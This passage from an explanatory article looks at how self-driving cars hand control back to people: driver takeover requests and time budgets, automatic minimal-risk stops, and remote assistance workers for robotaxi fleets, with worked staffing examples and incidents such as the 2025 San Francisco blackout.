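Monitoring requests are well suited to cars that rarely hand over control. The car can issue them at many places where it might need help, so the driver regularly practices looking up and understanding a scene. A request that isn't followed by a takeover takes only a few seconds of the driver's attention, but drivers might start ignoring requests if hardly any led to a takeover. The method also requires that likely trouble spots be predictable, for example from a detailed map, so it can't prepare drivers for a sudden fault or a hazard that the car has failed to detect.

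To study how much time a driver needs to understand a scene, Lu had 34 people watch traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds and then reconstruct the positions of the cars. Their accuracy about the number of cars stopped improving once clips reached somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. Norman's rough estimate of ten seconds to understand an anomaly falls within this range, although reconstructing traffic is a different task.

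Understanding the scene did not guarantee a good decision. In a later experiment, 32 people watched similar clips and chose whether to brake, steer left, steer right or leave the automation on. For nine-second clips that contained a hazard, they chose correctly only 75% of the time. They were already watching the screen when each clip began, unlike a driver who first has to put down a phone.

Longer time budgets could compensate for some loss of practice, but they would have to grow by much more than the median takeover time. Suppose takeover times vary in proportion to their median, as in the driver model with a fixed spread. If lack of practice raised the median from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds, a carmaker would have to extend a ten-second budget to 14 seconds to keep the same share of drivers from responding too late. At 130 km/h, the car would need to detect the problem about 140 metres farther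 away. Liang and colleagues also warn that overly long budgets make drivers less alert.

A camera that monitors the driver could help the car decide when to request a takeover, giving more time to someone who is reading than to someone watching the road. But most of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track were already looking ahead, so tracking drivers' gaze solves only part of the problem.

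These measures give the driver more time in a silent failure only if the car can first detect the failure. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should "fail obviously" and monitor themselves for signs that they are masking a problem. A car steering steadily against the pull of a deflating tyre could warn the driver before it can no longer compensate. Such warnings would turn some silent failures into takeover requests. But the warning system could also fail, and drivers are unlikely to check one that has worked for years.

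### Stopping without the driver

An automatic response removes the need for the driver to be ready. Bainbridge recommended an automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap. This option is usually available in a car, although she noted that it is not available to an aircraft in flight. She wrote that engineers should not build a system if a failure would be too fast for a person to handle, they cannot provide a reliable automatic response, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

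Rare handoffs make automatic stopping more attractive. Suppose 4% of automatic stops fail, and a failed stop is as harmful as a failed takeover. Drivers fail 2% of handoffs in car A, so it should ask the driver to take over, but they fail 10% in car C, so it should stop instead. Stopping is also less inconvenient when handoffs are rare. If the cars always stopped instead of handing over, car A would stop 12 times a year, which few owners would accept, while car C would stop about once every eight years.

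The 4% is invented, and the real figure would depend heavily on whether the car could reach a hard shoulder. A car with a damaged sensor may be unable to change lanes. The car therefore needs backup sensors, brakes and steering, which make it more expensive.

The minimal risk manoeuvre in current Level 3 cars, an automatic stop, protects a driver who is asleep or misses the takeover request. It helps less when a driver responds promptly but misunderstands the situation, because taking the wheel cancels the stop. A driver who has not taken over for years might be safer in a car that checks for dangerous inputs or keeps assisting for the first few seconds after the takeover.

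### Sharing rare problems among remote workers

Driverless taxis and lorries have no driver to fall back on, but remote workers can help when the automation is uncertain what to do. The vehicle sends a question with camera images, and a worker replies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's remote agents answer specific requests and do not monitor cars continuously. The automation keeps driving the car and can reject their advice.

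Other companies give their remote staff different amounts of control. Aurora's remote specialists cannot steer, brake or accelerate its driverless lorries, according to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. If no specialist answers, the lorry performs a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. At Waymo, only an American team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla's remote workers can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

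Remote help is mostly for situations that can wait. Waymo's signals take a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, and the remote worker then needs time to look at the scene and answer. In an emergency at motorway speed, the car has to brake or steer by itself.

With remote assistance, workers can handle cases often even if each car rarely needs help, because many cars share the same workers. Suppose that 1,000 cars each need help once a month and a company employs 20 remote workers. Each worker would handle about 50 cases a month, while a private owner of one of these cars would handle only 12 a year. If each car needed help a fifth as often, each worker would handle only 10 cases a month, but expanding the fleet to 5,000 cars with the same 20 workers would bring the number back to 50.

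Waymo plans to grow on about that scale, from 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In February, it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock would take nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week, or about one for every ten cars. Private cars spend most of the day parked, so they would probably need fewer workers per car.

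Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week in February, or about 340 miles for each hour that an agent was on duty. If a car needed help every 100 miles, each agent would get between three and four requests an hour. If it needed help every 10,000 miles, an agent would spend about 29 hours on duty between requests. The true rate is unknown because all seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to disclose it.

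Even a busy worker may rarely see a particular kind of problem. If one case in 1,000 involves a school bus, each worker in the 20-worker example would see one about every 20 months. The trade publication School Bus Fleet reported that a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, sent a remote agent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered incorrectly, and the car illegally passed the bus. Waymo had said that its cars could reject unsuitable advice, but this one followed the incorrect answer. There is no evidence that rarity caused the agent's mistake, which could have resulted from a confusing image or poor training.

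Employers can train remote workers in ways that would be impractical for private drivers. Aurora's specialists take courses, watch experienced colleagues, practise with help and undergo assessments. A company could also add recorded problems to a worker's queue, as airports do when they show baggage screeners images of fictional weapons, and measure the worker's answers without putting a car at risk. The test cases would need to include unusual hazards, since practice with common ones may not prepare workers for them.

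Remote workers shared among cars can fall behind when many cars need help at once. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals but sometimes asked remote agents to confirm that it was safe to proceed. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo acknowledges that a surge in these requests created a backlog and that the delays added to congestion. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

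In the example with 1,000 cars, a queue could grow quickly. With 20 employees covering every hour of the week, only about five would be on duty at once. Together they would normally receive one to two requests an hour. If a blackout made 500 cars request help at the same time, and each request took three minutes, the five workers would need five hours to answer them all. The company could keep more people on call, or program the cars to handle traffic lights that have lost power without requesting help.

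Some problems also involve several cars. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, noted that robotaxis were blocking one another during the blackout, so remote staff might have needed to move certain cars first. Staff who handle requests from one car at a time may not see that the order matters.

Remote workers can help only with problems that the car detects. A driver at the wheel has at least some chance of noticing a failure that the car misses. Before a company removes the driver, its automation has to be safe enough without a driver to catch such failures.
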